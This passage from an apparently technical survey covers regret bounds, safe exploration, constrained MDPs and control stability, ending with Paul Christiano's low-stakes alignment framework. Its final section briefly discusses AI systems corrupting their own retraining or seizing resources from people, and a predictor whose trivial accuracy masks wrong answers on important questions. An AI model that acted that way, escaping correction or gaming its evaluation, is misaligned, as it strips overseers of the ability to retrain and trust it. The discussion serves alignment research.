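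The algorithm also performs worse, because at the learning rate that minimizes the bound, one disaster reduces an action's weight by only 0.4%. If one of the ten actions causes a disaster every time and the others never do, Hedge causes about 25 disasters on average before it nearly stops choosing that action. A higher learning rate would make Hedge drop the action sooner but weaken the guarantee against an opponent.

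### Unlucky runs

Most bandit theory concerns expected regret. An expected regret of 100 could mean a regret of 100 in every run, or 100,000 in one run out of a thousand and none in the rest. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, showed that algorithms tuned for the lowest expected regret are prone to rare but very bad runs. They studied algorithms that achieve the Lai–Robbins rate, including KL-UCB and Thompson sampling. For many payout distributions, including the normal distribution, the tail of the regret over a long run is roughly

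P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

for large x, up to a fixed fraction of the number of pulls T. The approximation is right about the power of x but ignores factors that grow more slowly. Very roughly, a run of a million pulls has a one in 1,000 chance of a regret above 1,000, and a one in 100,000 chance of a regret above 100,000. The tail could hardly be heavier without making expected regret grow faster than ln T.

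The usual cause is a run of unusually low rewards from the best machine. An optimized algorithm mostly stops pulling a machine after a number of disappointing pulls proportional to ln T, so it can neglect the best machine for most of the run. The probability of that many bad draws shrinks exponentially in ln T, which means it falls only as a power of T. A worse machine could cause the same regret by giving unusually high rewards, but it would have to do so over a large share of all T pulls, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially in T.

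The regret tail is somewhat lighter for machines that pay either a dollar or nothing. Fan and Glynn's formula for KL-UCB gives a tail of about 1/x^1.79 for the pair that pay 60% and 40% of the time, and about 1/x^1.03 for a pair that pay 50% and 49% of the time.

Small errors in the algorithm's assumptions make the tail of the regret distribution heavier. In one of Fan and Glynn's examples, KL-UCB is designed for independent payouts, but each payout has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous payout from the same machine. Expected regret then grows at least about as fast as T^(2/3), rather than logarithmically in T.

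A lighter tail requires only a moderate increase in expected regret. If KL-UCB explores 1 + b times as much, the probability that its regret exceeds x falls to about 1/x^(1+b) or less. Doubling the exploration therefore cuts the chance of a regret above 1,000 from roughly one in a thousand to one in a million. Expected regret roughly doubles but still grows only like ln T.

*A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (2022) sets a stricter standard by requiring the probability of linear regret to shrink exponentially in some power of T. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) works out the full trade-off between expected regret and the tail of the regret distribution, showing that the tail can be lighter if the designer lets expected regret grow faster. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*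 (2025) gives the first analysis of the regret tail for standard optimistic algorithms in episodic MDPs.

These results limit how often the total is large, but not how large a single loss can be.

### Counting violations separately

A constrained MDP adds a safety cost and a limit to an ordinary MDP. A policy satisfies the constraint if its expected total cost in an episode is no higher than the limit, and the comparator is the best policy that does so. A learner that exceeds the limit can earn more than this comparator and have negative regret, so theorists count violations separately. Let C(πₖ) be the expected cost of the policy the learner follows in episode k, and τ the limit. There are two ways to add up the violations:

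Signed violation = Σ (C(πₖ) − τ)

Positive violation = Σ max{0, C(πₖ) − τ}

Suppose a delivery robot has a limit of 0.1 on its expected damage per episode. A reckless policy earns 12 per episode with expected damage of 0.2, and a timid one earns 8 with none. If the robot can only use one of these policies or randomize between them, its best permitted policy picks each with probability 1/2, earning 10 on average with expected damage of 0.1. A learner that alternates between reckless and timid episodes has the same averages, so after 1,000 episodes its regret and its signed violation are both zero. But its positive violation is 50, because it exceeded the limit by 0.1 in each of the 500 reckless episodes.

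Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, proved bounds of order √K over K episodes on both regret and constraint violation for four algorithms. Two of them solve a linear program in every episode, and their bounds cover positive violation, which counts only the amounts by which episodes exceed the limits. The other two need less computation, but their bounds cover only signed violation, which lets episodes below the limits offset episodes above them ("error cancellations").

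The algorithms that need less computation look for a policy that maximizes reward minus a penalty weight times the damage. They raise the weight after an episode that exceeds the damage limit and lower it after one that stays below the limit. For the robot, the reckless policy scores higher whenever the weight is below 20. The robot then drives recklessly until the weight rises above 20, switches to the timid policy, and the weight falls again. The policy and the weight behave like two no-regret players in a zero-sum game, whose averages converge while their strategies keep cycling.

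Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that the cancellations come from these real swings, not from a loose proof. They reduce the swings by adding a reward for keeping the policy random and a term that discourages large Lagrange multipliers, the weights on constraint violations. This gave the first efficient algorithm of this type with sublinear positive violation, though the bound still grows as T^0.93 over T episodes. Stradi, Marchesi and Castiglioni (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, improved it to √T. Ignoring constants, T^0.93 is about 380,000 over a million episodes, while √T is 1,000.

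Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, reduced positive violation further. Their algorithm uses a stricter limit than the real one, with a safety margin that starts large and shrinks as data accumulate. Total positive violation stays nearly constant however long the run, but in exchange regret is of order T^(5/6), or 100,000 over a million episodes. They argue that this kind of guarantee suits power grids and automated anaesthesia, where a few severe failures can do irreversible harm.

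Other recent papers extend these guarantees to harder settings. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) achieves the √K rate for regret and positive violation even when rewards change arbitrarily between episodes. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) removes the need for resets, but its regret is of order T^(2/3). *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) achieves √T regret and violation in a single continuing run.

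### No violation in any episode

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, showed that a learner can, with high probability, avoid all violations if it starts out knowing a policy whose expected cost c₀ is below the limit τ. The learner follows this policy until it has enough data to consider others. It then considers only policies that stay within the limit on a pessimistic estimate of cost, and picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. Its regret is of order √K/(τ − c₀), which grows as c₀ approaches the limit because the learner has less room to experiment safely. If the learner knows that a strictly safe policy exists but not which one it is, a second algorithm keeps total violation below a constant. This total is signed, however, so episodes below the limit can offset violations in other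 episodes.

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, achieved constant positive violation in that case while letting an opponent set the rewards. They note that avoiding a collision does not undo an earlier crash. They also cite a proof that no learner can combine sublinear regret with zero violation without such prior knowledge, even when choosing between slot machines, because any machine it hasn't tried might break the limit.

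When the learner knows a safe policy, it randomizes at the start of each episode between that policy and a more promising one. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 0.1, the safe policy has an expected cost of 0.05, and the promising one might have an expected cost as high as 0.3. The learner chooses the safe policy with probability 0.8, so its expected cost is at most 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.1.

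Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, found the best possible rate for this problem. Let d be the margin by which the known policy stays below the limit, and ρ the largest margin that any policy achieves. Their algorithm first searches for a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2, staying within the limit throughout, and then uses it as the new safe policy. Its regret is of order

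√T/ρ + 1/(dρ)

and they prove a matching lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors. With d = 0.01, ρ = 0.5 and a million episodes, this comes to 2,200. Without the search the rate is √T/d, or 100,000.

"Zero violation" means only that the expected cost stays within the limit. A robot that tosses a coin before every trip and drives recklessly on heads never violates its constraint, yet it makes as many reckless trips on average as the robot that alternates. If a crash costs 1 and everything else costs 0, a limit of 0.001 per episode allows an average of 1,000 crashes over a million episodes, about as many full-cost mistakes as Hedge's regret bound allowed.

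Lowering the limit brings back the problem with large disasters. If the limit is zero, no policy can be strictly below it, so the theorems don't apply. If the limit is one crash per million episodes, ρ can be at most one in a million, and √T/ρ is smaller than T only after a trillion episodes.

The learner also has to observe the costs, which are nearly always zero when disasters are rare. It takes about 3,000 episodes without a crash to be 95% confident that a policy crashes less than once in a thousand episodes, and about three million to be equally confident that it crashes less than once in a million.

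### Starting from something safe

Other methods limit how far a learner may depart from a choice that is already safe. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a company that wants to experiment with its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. After every round, the learner's total reward must be at least a fraction 1 − α (90% in this example) of what the default website would have earned.

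Suppose the default earns 50 cents a round and α is 0.1. Each round of the default adds 5 cents to a budget, and trying a design that earns nothing removes 45 cents, so the learner must first play the default nine times. The Conservative UCB algorithm tries the design that UCB recommends if a pessimistic estimate of the budget stays at or above zero, and otherwise plays the default. Building the whole budget at the start would multiply the worst-case regret bound by about 20 in this example. Conservative UCB only adds a term to the bound, and Wu and colleagues prove that some added term is unavoidable.

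The budget lets past gains offset later losses. After a million rounds of the default, the budget is 50,000 dollars, enough to cover about 111,000 rounds with no revenue. Offsetting losses this way makes sense for a company's cash but not for patients' lives. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020), motivated by health care and investment, applies the limit to the rewards the learner actually receives instead of their expected values, but it still lets early gains offset later losses.

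SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, requires every trial to be safe. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses a version of it to tune the controller of a small drone. The algorithm starts with settings that are already safe and uses a statistical model to predict the performance of others. It tests only settings whose performance it classifies as above a safety threshold. Among those that might be the best or might reveal more safe settings, it picks the one whose performance is most uncertain.

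The original method relies on performance changing smoothly. If a setting scores 10, the threshold is 6 and the score can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, then every setting within 2 units is safe. The designer has to know this maximum slope. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) points out that SafeOpt may never find the best setting if unsafe ones separate it from the starting point. The paper avoids this by assuming a richer set of safe settings at the start.

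In an MDP, a place can be safe to visit but impossible to leave. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) extends SafeOpt to a rover exploring unknown terrain, and requires that the rover can get back. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, had already defined safety as the ability to return. In their model, someone may recall a robot at a random time, and the robot's policy is safe if the robot can then get home with at least a chosen probability, such as 0.95.

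The robot needs a single return plan that achieves this probability over all the environments it considers possible. Suppose the way home is on the left in half of them and on the right in the other half, and a wrong turn can't be undone. A way home exists in every environment, but any single plan has only an even chance of taking it. Moldovan and Abbeel also show that safety depends on the whole policy, so a list of safe states isn't enough. For example, a step with a small risk of breakdown may be acceptable once but not a hundred times.

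Deciding whether any policy meets their definition is NP-hard, so they use a stricter condition that is easier to check. As a result, the robot may explore less than it safely could. In simulations that included Martian terrain, their method explored better than standard ones, but they did not prove a regret bound.

The methods differ in their guarantees and in what the learner needs beforehand. All the guarantees about reward, trials and cost in this table hold with high probability.

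| Method | Guarantee | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative UCB (Wu and colleagues) | Total expected reward stays above a fixed share of the default's | A safe default; actions without lasting effects |
| SafeOpt | Every trial scores above the threshold | Safe starting settings; smooth performance; trials that don't affect later ones |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | The robot can get home with a chosen probability | A prior that lets it judge places before visiting them |
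| Liu and colleagues, first algorithm | Expected cost stays within the limit in every episode | A strictly safe policy; observed costs; resets |
| Zuo and colleagues | Total positive violation stays nearly constant | Existence of a strictly safe policy; observed costs; resets |

### Safety in the reward or the comparator

Regret can account for crashes if the designer includes them in the reward. When the designer knows how many deliveries would offset a crash, this is the right approach, and a separate constraint adds nothing. However, the regret bound grows with the range of payoffs, so it becomes uninformative when offsetting one crash takes a million deliveries.

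If the designer instead wants to keep damage within a limit, a fixed penalty may not enforce it. The delivery robot should always be reckless if the penalty is below 20 and always timid if it is above 20. At exactly 20, all its policies are equally good, so a robot that is always reckless has no regret but does twice the permitted damage. Efroni and colleagues give the general reason, which is that the best policy in a constrained MDP may need to randomize, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a best policy that doesn't.

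Measuring regret against a default action works better. Wu and colleagues note that their constraint is equivalent to a limit on this regret. Suppose the default action earns a total reward of 500,000 over a million rounds without a disaster, and a disaster subtracts a million from the total reward. A learner that causes one disaster has a regret of about 500,000 against the default, even if it earns the maximum in every other round. Keeping this regret below 100 in every run would therefore rule out disasters.

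A bound on regret against the default has to hold in nearly every run and stay small compared with the loss from a single disaster. Sublinear regret isn't enough, because a bound that grows like √T eventually exceeds the loss from any disaster. An expected regret below 100 isn't enough either, since it could still allow a disaster in one run out of 5,000.

The default policy must also remain safe after the learner has tried something else. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that in an MDP, an experiment can lead to a state where even the default policy performs badly. Plaut and colleagues build safety into both the payoff, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the comparator, which is a mentor. Their learner never observes these payoffs, and it finds out what is safe by asking the mentor.

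## What control theory asks for instead: stability and worst-case error

Control theory is the engineering of systems that need constant correction, such as engines and aircraft. A controller repeatedly measures the system's state and chooses an input. *Introduction to Online Nonstochastic Control* (Hazan and Singh, 2022) gives James Watt's steam engine governor as an early example. Two metal balls spin with the engine's shaft, and when the shaft speeds up, they rise and reduce the flow of steam. A modern example is a medical ventilator, which adjusts the flow of air so that the pressure follows a set pattern.

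### Bounded signals and vanishing error

Adaptive control is the branch of control theory for systems whose properties are partly unknown. Gibson and Acharya (2025), in *Regret Analysis*, describe its two usual aims. The first is to prove that every changing quantity, including the controller's own estimates, stays bounded. The second is to prove that the error, the gap between what the system does and what it should do, goes to zero or at least stays within a limited range.

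Regret analysis usually assumes boundedness from the start, as the bounds for Hedge and gradient descent do. The assumption is reasonable for many prediction problems, where a bad estimate does not affect the data that arrive next. In a control system, a bad estimate leads to a bad input, which changes the state the controller observes next. Gibson and Acharya therefore call assuming boundedness a "non starter" in control. They also recall that early engineers used rules of thumb to adjust controllers during operation, and that an experimental X-15 aircraft with such a controller crashed in 1967. Several decades of work on robust adaptive control followed.

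The two fields also choose learning rates differently. Suppose a learner estimates a number θ from pairs x and y, where y = θx. Each step of gradient descent on half the squared prediction error, with learning rate η, multiplies the error in the estimate by 1 − ηx². Regret analysis often uses a rate that shrinks over time, such as 1/√t, which is 0.1 at step 100. If x is 10 at that step, the estimate's error grows ninefold and changes sign. Online learning theorists prevent this by setting the rate according to a known limit on the gradient's size and by moving the estimate back whenever it leaves a bounded set.

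A typical rate in adaptive control is 1/(1 + x²), which divides the error by 101 when x is 10 and never increases it. Gibson and Acharya show that with such a rate and bounded x, the sum of the squared prediction errors never exceeds a fixed limit, so the prediction error goes to zero. This is stronger than sublinear regret, which allows occasional large errors forever if they become rare enough. However, the proof assumes one true θ and no noise, a much narrower problem than regret bounds cover. With bounded disturbances, Gibson and Acharya prove only that everything stays bounded.

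### A burst that the growth rate leaves out

Suppose x is a machine's distance from where it should be, and the distance grows by half at every step unless the controller's input u corrects it:

x(t+1) = 1.5 x(t) + u(t)

If the controller does nothing for 20 steps, the error grows by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. A drone that started one centimetre off course would end up about 33 metres off course.

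The usual cost in this kind of problem is x² + u² per step. Starting from an error of 1, the squared errors add up to about 20 million, and the input that finally brings the machine back adds another 25 million. The best controller's total cost would have been 2.6. The regret is therefore about 45 million, and it never increases again without further disturbances. If the controller's later learning adds √T, the total is still "of order √T", although √T takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps to reach 45 million, or about 64,000 years at 1,000 steps a second.

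A complete regret bound would include the 45 million, but stating only the growth rate in T leaves it out. Even the complete bound assumes that the machine survives and that the controller can apply an input of nearly 5,000. If the largest possible input is 1, the controller can't reduce an error above 2, because without correction an error that large grows by more than 1 each step. The error reaches 2.25 after two uncorrected steps, so the controller can no longer reduce it.

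Some learners can't avoid an early burst in which the state grows very large. Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, studied a learner that has a single run in which to control an unknown linear system. It starts without a stabilizing controller, one that keeps the state bounded as long as the disturbances are bounded. They proved that for every algorithm there is a system on which regret is exponential in the system's size, a measure that includes the number of state variables. This holds even without disturbances, because the state can grow exponentially before the learner has enough information to control it. Their algorithm first sends large inputs into the system to identify it. The regret from this phase doesn't depend on T, so the algorithm's total regret is still sublinear in T.

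### Regret for linear systems

Most regret bounds for control avoid this cost by assuming the learner is given a stabilizing controller. The standard problem is the linear-quadratic regulator, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and input plus random noise, and the cost is quadratic. Regret over T steps is the learner's total cost minus T times the lowest achievable average cost.

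A 2011 algorithm achieved regret of order √T but required an impractical amount of computation. *Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2018) gave the first efficient algorithm with a high-probability guarantee of sublinear regret that didn't rely on uncheckable assumptions. The algorithm adds random noise to its control inputs to learn about the system, and periodically designs a new controller that must stabilize every system consistent with the data. The system therefore remains stable throughout with high probability.

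Dean and colleagues' regret bound is of order T^(2/3), which comes from balancing two sources of regret. Added noise with variance s contributes about s per step. After T steps, the estimates of the system are off by about 1/√(sT), and they bound the resulting regret per step by a multiple of this error. The two contributions are equal when s = T^(−1/3), which gives a total of T^(2/3). In 2019, Mania, Tu and Recht showed that once the estimates are close, the second contribution is proportional to the square of the error. It is then about 1/(sT), so the best s is 1/√T and regret falls to order √T. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, this reduces regret from 10,000 to 1,000. Recht has since questioned how useful regret is.

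*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) extended the √T bound to every linear system that some controller can stabilize. It also proved that no algorithm can do better in general, which disproved a conjecture that logarithmic regret was possible. Learning is difficult because a good controller produces uninformative data. Suppose the true system is either 1.5x + u or 1.6x + 1.1u. If the controller always sets u = −x, the next state is 0.5x plus noise in both cases, so the learner can't tell from the data which system it is. It has to deviate from a good rule to find out, which adds to its regret.

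Most of these guarantees allow a small probability of failure. In a bandit problem, a failed run loses at most one point per round, but an unstable system's losses have no such limit. A one in 1,000 chance of the 45 million burst adds about 45,000 to expected regret. *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (2024) therefore bounds expected regret, and accounts separately for runs in which the state or the controller exceeds a preset limit.

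*Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets* (Liu, 2026) examines learners that see only noisy measurements of the state. The best achievable regret can be bounded, logarithmic, a power of T with exponent below 1, or linear, depending on which systems the learner considers possible. It is bounded if the same controller is optimal for all of them. In one of the paper's examples of linear regret, an unmeasured part of the state affects the cost, and the best input depends on an unknown number θ. The measurements are the same for every θ and every input, so the learner can never find out θ. If the cost depends only on measured quantities and inputs, the best regret is at most of order √T.

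Liu's learner doesn't need a stabilizing controller at the start. Finding one adds at most a logarithmic term to expected regret, but the constant in front of the logarithm can be large.

### Disturbances of any kind

In *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues, 2019), an opponent chooses the disturbances, up to a fixed size, and a convex cost for each step. The comparator is the best rule of the form u = −Kx among those that stabilize the system by a set margin. The controller is given the system's dynamics, so it can calculate each disturbance after it occurs. It sets the system's input to the output of a fixed stabilizing rule plus a weighted sum of recent disturbances. The cost is convex in these weights, so gradient descent can adjust them, and the regret is at most of order √T log T.

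This is a form of policy regret, so the effects of past inputs have to fade, and the stabilizing rule ensures that they do. If the rule turns 1.5x into 0.5x, less than 0.1% of a disturbance remains after ten steps. Without the rule, the disturbance would have grown 58-fold. The regret bound therefore requires the designer to make the system stable beforehand.

Later work extended these results. *The Nonstochastic Control Problem* (2019) gave a regret bound of order T^(2/3) for unknown systems, and *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) achieved logarithmic regret for known ones. Hazan and Singh's textbook on the approach, *Introduction to Online Control*, came out in 2026. *Revisiting Regret Benchmarks in Online Non-Stochastic Control* (2025) still assumes a stable system, and argues that this loses little generality because a designer can first add a stabilizing rule.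 This argument is reasonable when the designer knows the system well enough to find such a rule. Otherwise, Chen and Hazan's start-up cost applies.

### Worst-case cost and worst-case regret

Robust control also prepares for arbitrary disturbances, but traditionally without a comparator. The energy of a disturbance is the sum of its squared values over the run. An H-infinity controller minimizes

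max over disturbances of (total cost) / (energy)

If this maximum is 9, a disturbance with energy 1 can never cause a total cost above 9. When the cost is x² + u², the error x can therefore never exceed 3. This directly limits bursts, which a growth rate in T doesn't do.

Agarwal and colleagues call this approach "overly pessimistic". Goel and Hassibi (2021), in *Regret-optimal Estimation and Control*, keep the worst case but change the measure, minimizing

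max over disturbances of (total cost − clairvoyant cost) / (energy)

The clairvoyant controller knows all the disturbances in advance and responds in the best possible way. Suppose that a storm and a breeze are the only possible disturbances, that each has an energy of 1, and that the designer has two controllers to choose from:

| | Cost in the storm | Cost in the breeze |
|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 9 | 7 |
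| Controller B | 10 | 3 |
| Clairvoyant controller | 8 | 1 |

The H-infinity criterion selects A, because its highest cost is 9 and B's is 10. The regret-optimal criterion selects B, because its largest regret is 2 and A's is 6. Savage made the same change to Wald's rule in 1951, replacing the largest cost with the largest regret.

B costs more than A in the storm, where even the clairvoyant controller does badly. *Optimal Competitive-Ratio Control* (2022) notes this weakness of regret-optimal control and studies the ratio of a controller's cost to the clairvoyant controller's cost instead of the difference. How much the weakness matters depends on whether the machine can withstand a cost of 10. If it breaks at 9.5, the designer should choose A, however well B does in a breeze.

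Goel and Hassibi showed how to turn the regret-optimal problem into an H-infinity problem with twice as many state variables, which engineers can solve with existing methods. In their experiments, regret-optimal controllers often did much better than standard ones across many kinds of disturbance. The method requires an accurate model of the system. *Robust Regret Optimal Control* (2023) allows for errors in the model, but its comparator is the clairvoyant controller for the system as modelled.

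### When a regret bound implies stability

A regret-optimal controller's regret is at most a fixed multiple of the disturbances' energy. If the disturbances stay equally strong, their energy grows in proportion to T, and so does this bound. Linear regret counts as failure in online learning, but *Implications of Regret on Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Karapetyan, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2022) proves that linear regret is enough to guarantee stability in some linear settings.

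Without stability, the sum of squared errors over T steps can grow faster than linearly in T. Suppose a rule leaves the system at x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t), starting from x(0) = 0, and the disturbance w is 1 at every step. The error after t steps is t, so the squared errors add up to about T³/3. With 0.5x(t) instead of x(t), the error never exceeds 2, so the total grows at most linearly. For linear systems that don't change over time, Karapetyan and colleagues prove that a fixed linear rule has linear regret if and only if it is asymptotically stable, meaning that the state stays bounded and returns to zero when the disturbances stop.

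The proof assumes that some linear rule can stabilize the system and that the comparator can too, since otherwise both could become unstable while regret stayed low. The regret bound must hold for every sequence of disturbances up to a given size. The controller's rule also can't depend on what has happened so far, which excludes controllers that learn during the run. Karapetyan and colleagues leave those to future work.

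The cost must also increase with the size of the state at every step. Discounting breaks this condition. Suppose that in the system 1.5x + u, each step's cost is given a quarter of the weight of the one before. The rule with the lowest total cost is then u = −0.44x, and the error grows by 6% a step, or about 340-fold in 100 steps. This rule is optimal, so it has no regret, but it is unstable. Karapetyan and colleagues use a discounted problem to show how regret can "hide" instability.

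Asymptotic stability doesn't rule out a burst either. A controller that waits 20 steps and then sets u = −x forever is asymptotically stable because it brings the error back to zero, even though the error first grows 3,300-fold. An engineer also needs to know how large the error can get before it shrinks.

For controllers that learn, *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) derives a weaker kind of stability from sublinear regret. The average squared output and input stay bounded, and their largest squared values grow more slowly than the number of steps, T. The largest error could still grow like T^0.4, reaching about 250 after a million steps and 4,000 after a billion. *Regret Bounds for Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (Boffi, Tu and Slotine, 2020) instead uses established stability theory to prove a regret bound of order √T.

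### Exploring while in service

Gibson and Acharya end by asking whether regret-optimal control is a good idea. Methods like Simchowitz and Foster's add noise to the inputs while the controller is in use, and reduce it over time to keep regret low. Gibson and Acharya doubt that anyone would let the controller of a critical system, such as an aircraft in flight, explore like this. They suggest separating learning from control, with as much exploration as possible in the learning phase and none in the control phase.

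The two systems that couldn't be distinguished from the data, 1.5x + u and 1.6x + 1.1u, support their argument. Setting u = −x halves the error at every step in both systems, although the resulting data never show which system is being controlled. With random disturbances, this controller's average cost is less than 3% above the lowest possible in either system. Exploring would recover at most that 3%, because the controller is already stable. Exploration is much more valuable when no stabilizing controller is known, but exploring in flight is also most dangerous then.

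## Alignment when no single decision matters much

Regret bounds are most informative when no single mistake can do much harm. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, built a research strategy around this limitation, using regret where only average performance matters and treating catastrophes as a separate problem.

### Points for trivial answers

In 2015 Christiano was asking what people could safely build out of an AI that predicts well, and he needed a precise definition of "predicts well". He proposed an online bound on external regret, which means that over any long sequence of questions, the AI scores nearly as well as the best predictor in some class. Unlike accuracy on a fixed distribution of questions, this guarantee still applies when the questions people ask change over time.

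Christiano also described how a predictor can meet the guarantee and still fail on important questions. If it is unusually accurate on trivial details, that accuracy can offset wrong answers to the important questions. Suppose it answers a million questions, of which 10,000 are important. The best rule in the comparator class gets every important question right and 5% of the others wrong, for a total of 49,500 mistakes. The predictor gets only 3% of the unimportant questions wrong, which is 29,700 mistakes. Even if it gets all 10,000 important questions wrong, it makes 39,700 mistakes in total, 9,800 fewer than the rule, so its regret is negative.

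The solution was to also compare the predictor with modified versions of itself, such as one that keeps its answers to unimportant questions but uses the rule's answers to important ones. That version makes 29,700 mistakes, so the predictor's regret against it is 10,000. Correct answers to unimportant questions no longer offset mistakes on important ones, because the modified version gets the same unimportant questions right. Internal and swap regret use the same kind of comparator.

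A regret bound protects important answers only if important questions are common enough. With ten modified versions as comparators, a bound the size of Hedge's allows about 1,073 extra mistakes over a million questions. If 10,000 of those questions are important, most of their answers are protected, but if only 1,000 are, the predictor could get them all wrong and still meet the bound. Some algorithms have a separate, smaller bound for each chosen subset of the questions, but the designer must then be able to identify which questions matter.

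In a 2018 discussion, Christiano said that the comparator class didn't have to be explicit. Saying that a model can learn a task roughly means that it competes with a class containing something that does the task. Another participant asked how anyone could derive a regret bound without knowing the size of the class. The question is fair because Hedge's bound depends on the number of comparators. For a neural network, the online guarantee is more of an analogy than a theorem.

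### The low-stakes setting

In 2021 Christiano applied the same idea to decisions. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Two quantities make this precise. The first, ρ, is the largest amount by which one decision can change expected total utility, assuming that the AI is aligned from then on. The other, k, is the latency: the number of decisions the AI makes before developers can train it on the results of an earlier one. Over T decisions, the goal is to lose no more utility, compared with an aligned model, than

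O(ρk√T)

where O means "up to a constant factor".

Suppose there are a million decisions, each of which can lose at most a millionth of the total value. Ignoring constants, the bound is 0.001 of the total value if k is 1. If k is 1,000, the bound is the total value, which guarantees nothing because the decisions can't lose more than that.

For convex losses, the factor of k is larger than necessary. Developers who retrain after every 1,000 decisions can treat each batch as a single round with a possible loss of 1,000ρ. Over the run's 1,000 rounds, the usual square-root bound is 1,000ρ × √1,000, or about 3% of the total value. In general, batching gives a bound of order ρ√(kT).

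The argument for the bound replaces an aligned model's decisions with the actual model's, one at a time. Let V₀ be the expected utility if the aligned model makes every decision. Let Vₜ be the expected utility if the actual model makes the first t decisions and the aligned model makes the rest. The total loss is then a sum of losses from single decisions:

V₀ − V_T = Σ (Vₜ₋₁ − Vₜ)

For example, if V falls from 10 to 9.8 with the first decision, stays at 9.8 with the second, and falls to 9.5 with the third, the total loss is 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.5. No term is larger than ρ. Each term is the loss in one round of an online learning problem, and if the losses are convex and k is 1, stochastic gradient descent keeps their sum to at most order ρ√T.

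Because V includes everything that happens later, this bound accounts for how the environment reacts, as policy regret does. It also excludes traps from the low-stakes setting. In the two-button example, the first press determines the whole payoff, so ρ equals the total value and the bound is useless.

If developers could compute these losses, they could keep training the model on the decisions it faces. The model might behave badly for a while after its inputs changed, but retraining would correct it while the total loss was still small. The main remaining problem would be outer alignment, which means finding an objective that captures what people want. Developers would not have to solve inner alignment, which roughly means guaranteeing beforehand that the model pursues that objective in unfamiliar situations.

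A setting can be low-stakes in this sense and still be dangerous. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI could still do enormous damage there if people didn't understand what the steps added up to.

### What the argument assumes

The √T bound holds for convex losses, which neural networks don't have. Christiano argues that when gradient descent fails to find the best model, the failure affects aligned and unaligned models alike, so the realistic comparator is the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method already requires an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. This is a reasonable guess, and Christiano knew of no experiments that contradicted it, but nobody has proved it in general. The 2025 research agenda from the UK government's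 AI Security Institute's alignment team notes that learning theory can show when training gets close to the optimum, "but only if everything is convex".

The argument also compares the model at each step with an aligned model of similar ability, so the comparator changes during the run, whereas ordinary regret uses a fixed one. Christiano suggests comparing the model with the best transformed version of itself, as in 2015, or with a single aligned model as capable as the final model.

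Retraining must also remain possible. Christiano requires that no AI system in the world can quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources from people. A decision that disabled retraining could affect everything afterwards, so its full consequences would count towards ρ. The low-stakes condition therefore rules out by assumption much of what people fear from misaligned AI. Developers need separate evidence that it holds before they can use the bound.

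A critic in the 2018 discussion objected that many small decisions can go wrong together. Voting among several answers helps against independent errors but not against errors with a common cause. The value of one decision can also depend on the others. For example, a wrong character can break a working program but makes no difference to one that already has a syntax error. The sum above allows for this by valuing each decision given the earlier ones, but someone still has to work out those values. Christiano would leave that to the overseer, who could penalise the first mistake according to how well the trained system is likely to do later.

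Nobody can compute the true utilities, because some effects of a decision take years to appear. Christiano therefore settles for doing as well as an aligned model in subjective expectation, meaning by the best estimate available at the time. A persistent error in that estimate adds a loss that grows linearly with the number of decisions. The regret bound in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) includes such a term. In the paper's simulations, auditing about one interaction in 20 was enough for the learner to identify which evaluators to trust. But if even the trusted evaluators have a constant bias, average regret does not go to zero.

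### Learning with catastrophes

Christiano described a model for the high-stakes case in 2016. A catastrophe is an event so bad that people won't accept it even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. The agent goes through a series of episodes, each with a reward between 0 and 1. An oracle can judge whether any sequence of observations and actions is catastrophic. Developers can consult it during training, even about invented situations, but the agent can't consult it while acting.

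Performance has two measures, the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if there isn't one. The comparator for reward is the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision. Because the two measures are separate, no amount of reward can offset a catastrophe.

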